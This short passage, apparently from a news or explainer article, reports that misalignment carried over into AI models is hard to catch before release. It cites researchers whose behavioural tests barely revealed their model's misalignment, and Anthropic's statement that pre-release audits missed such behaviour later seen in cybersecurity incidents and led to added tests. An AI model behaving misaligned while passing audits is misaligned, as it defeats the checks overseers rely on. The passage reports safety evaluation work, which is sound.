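This kind of carry-over is also hard to detect before release. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed their model's misalignment. In a post on cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says it found no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.
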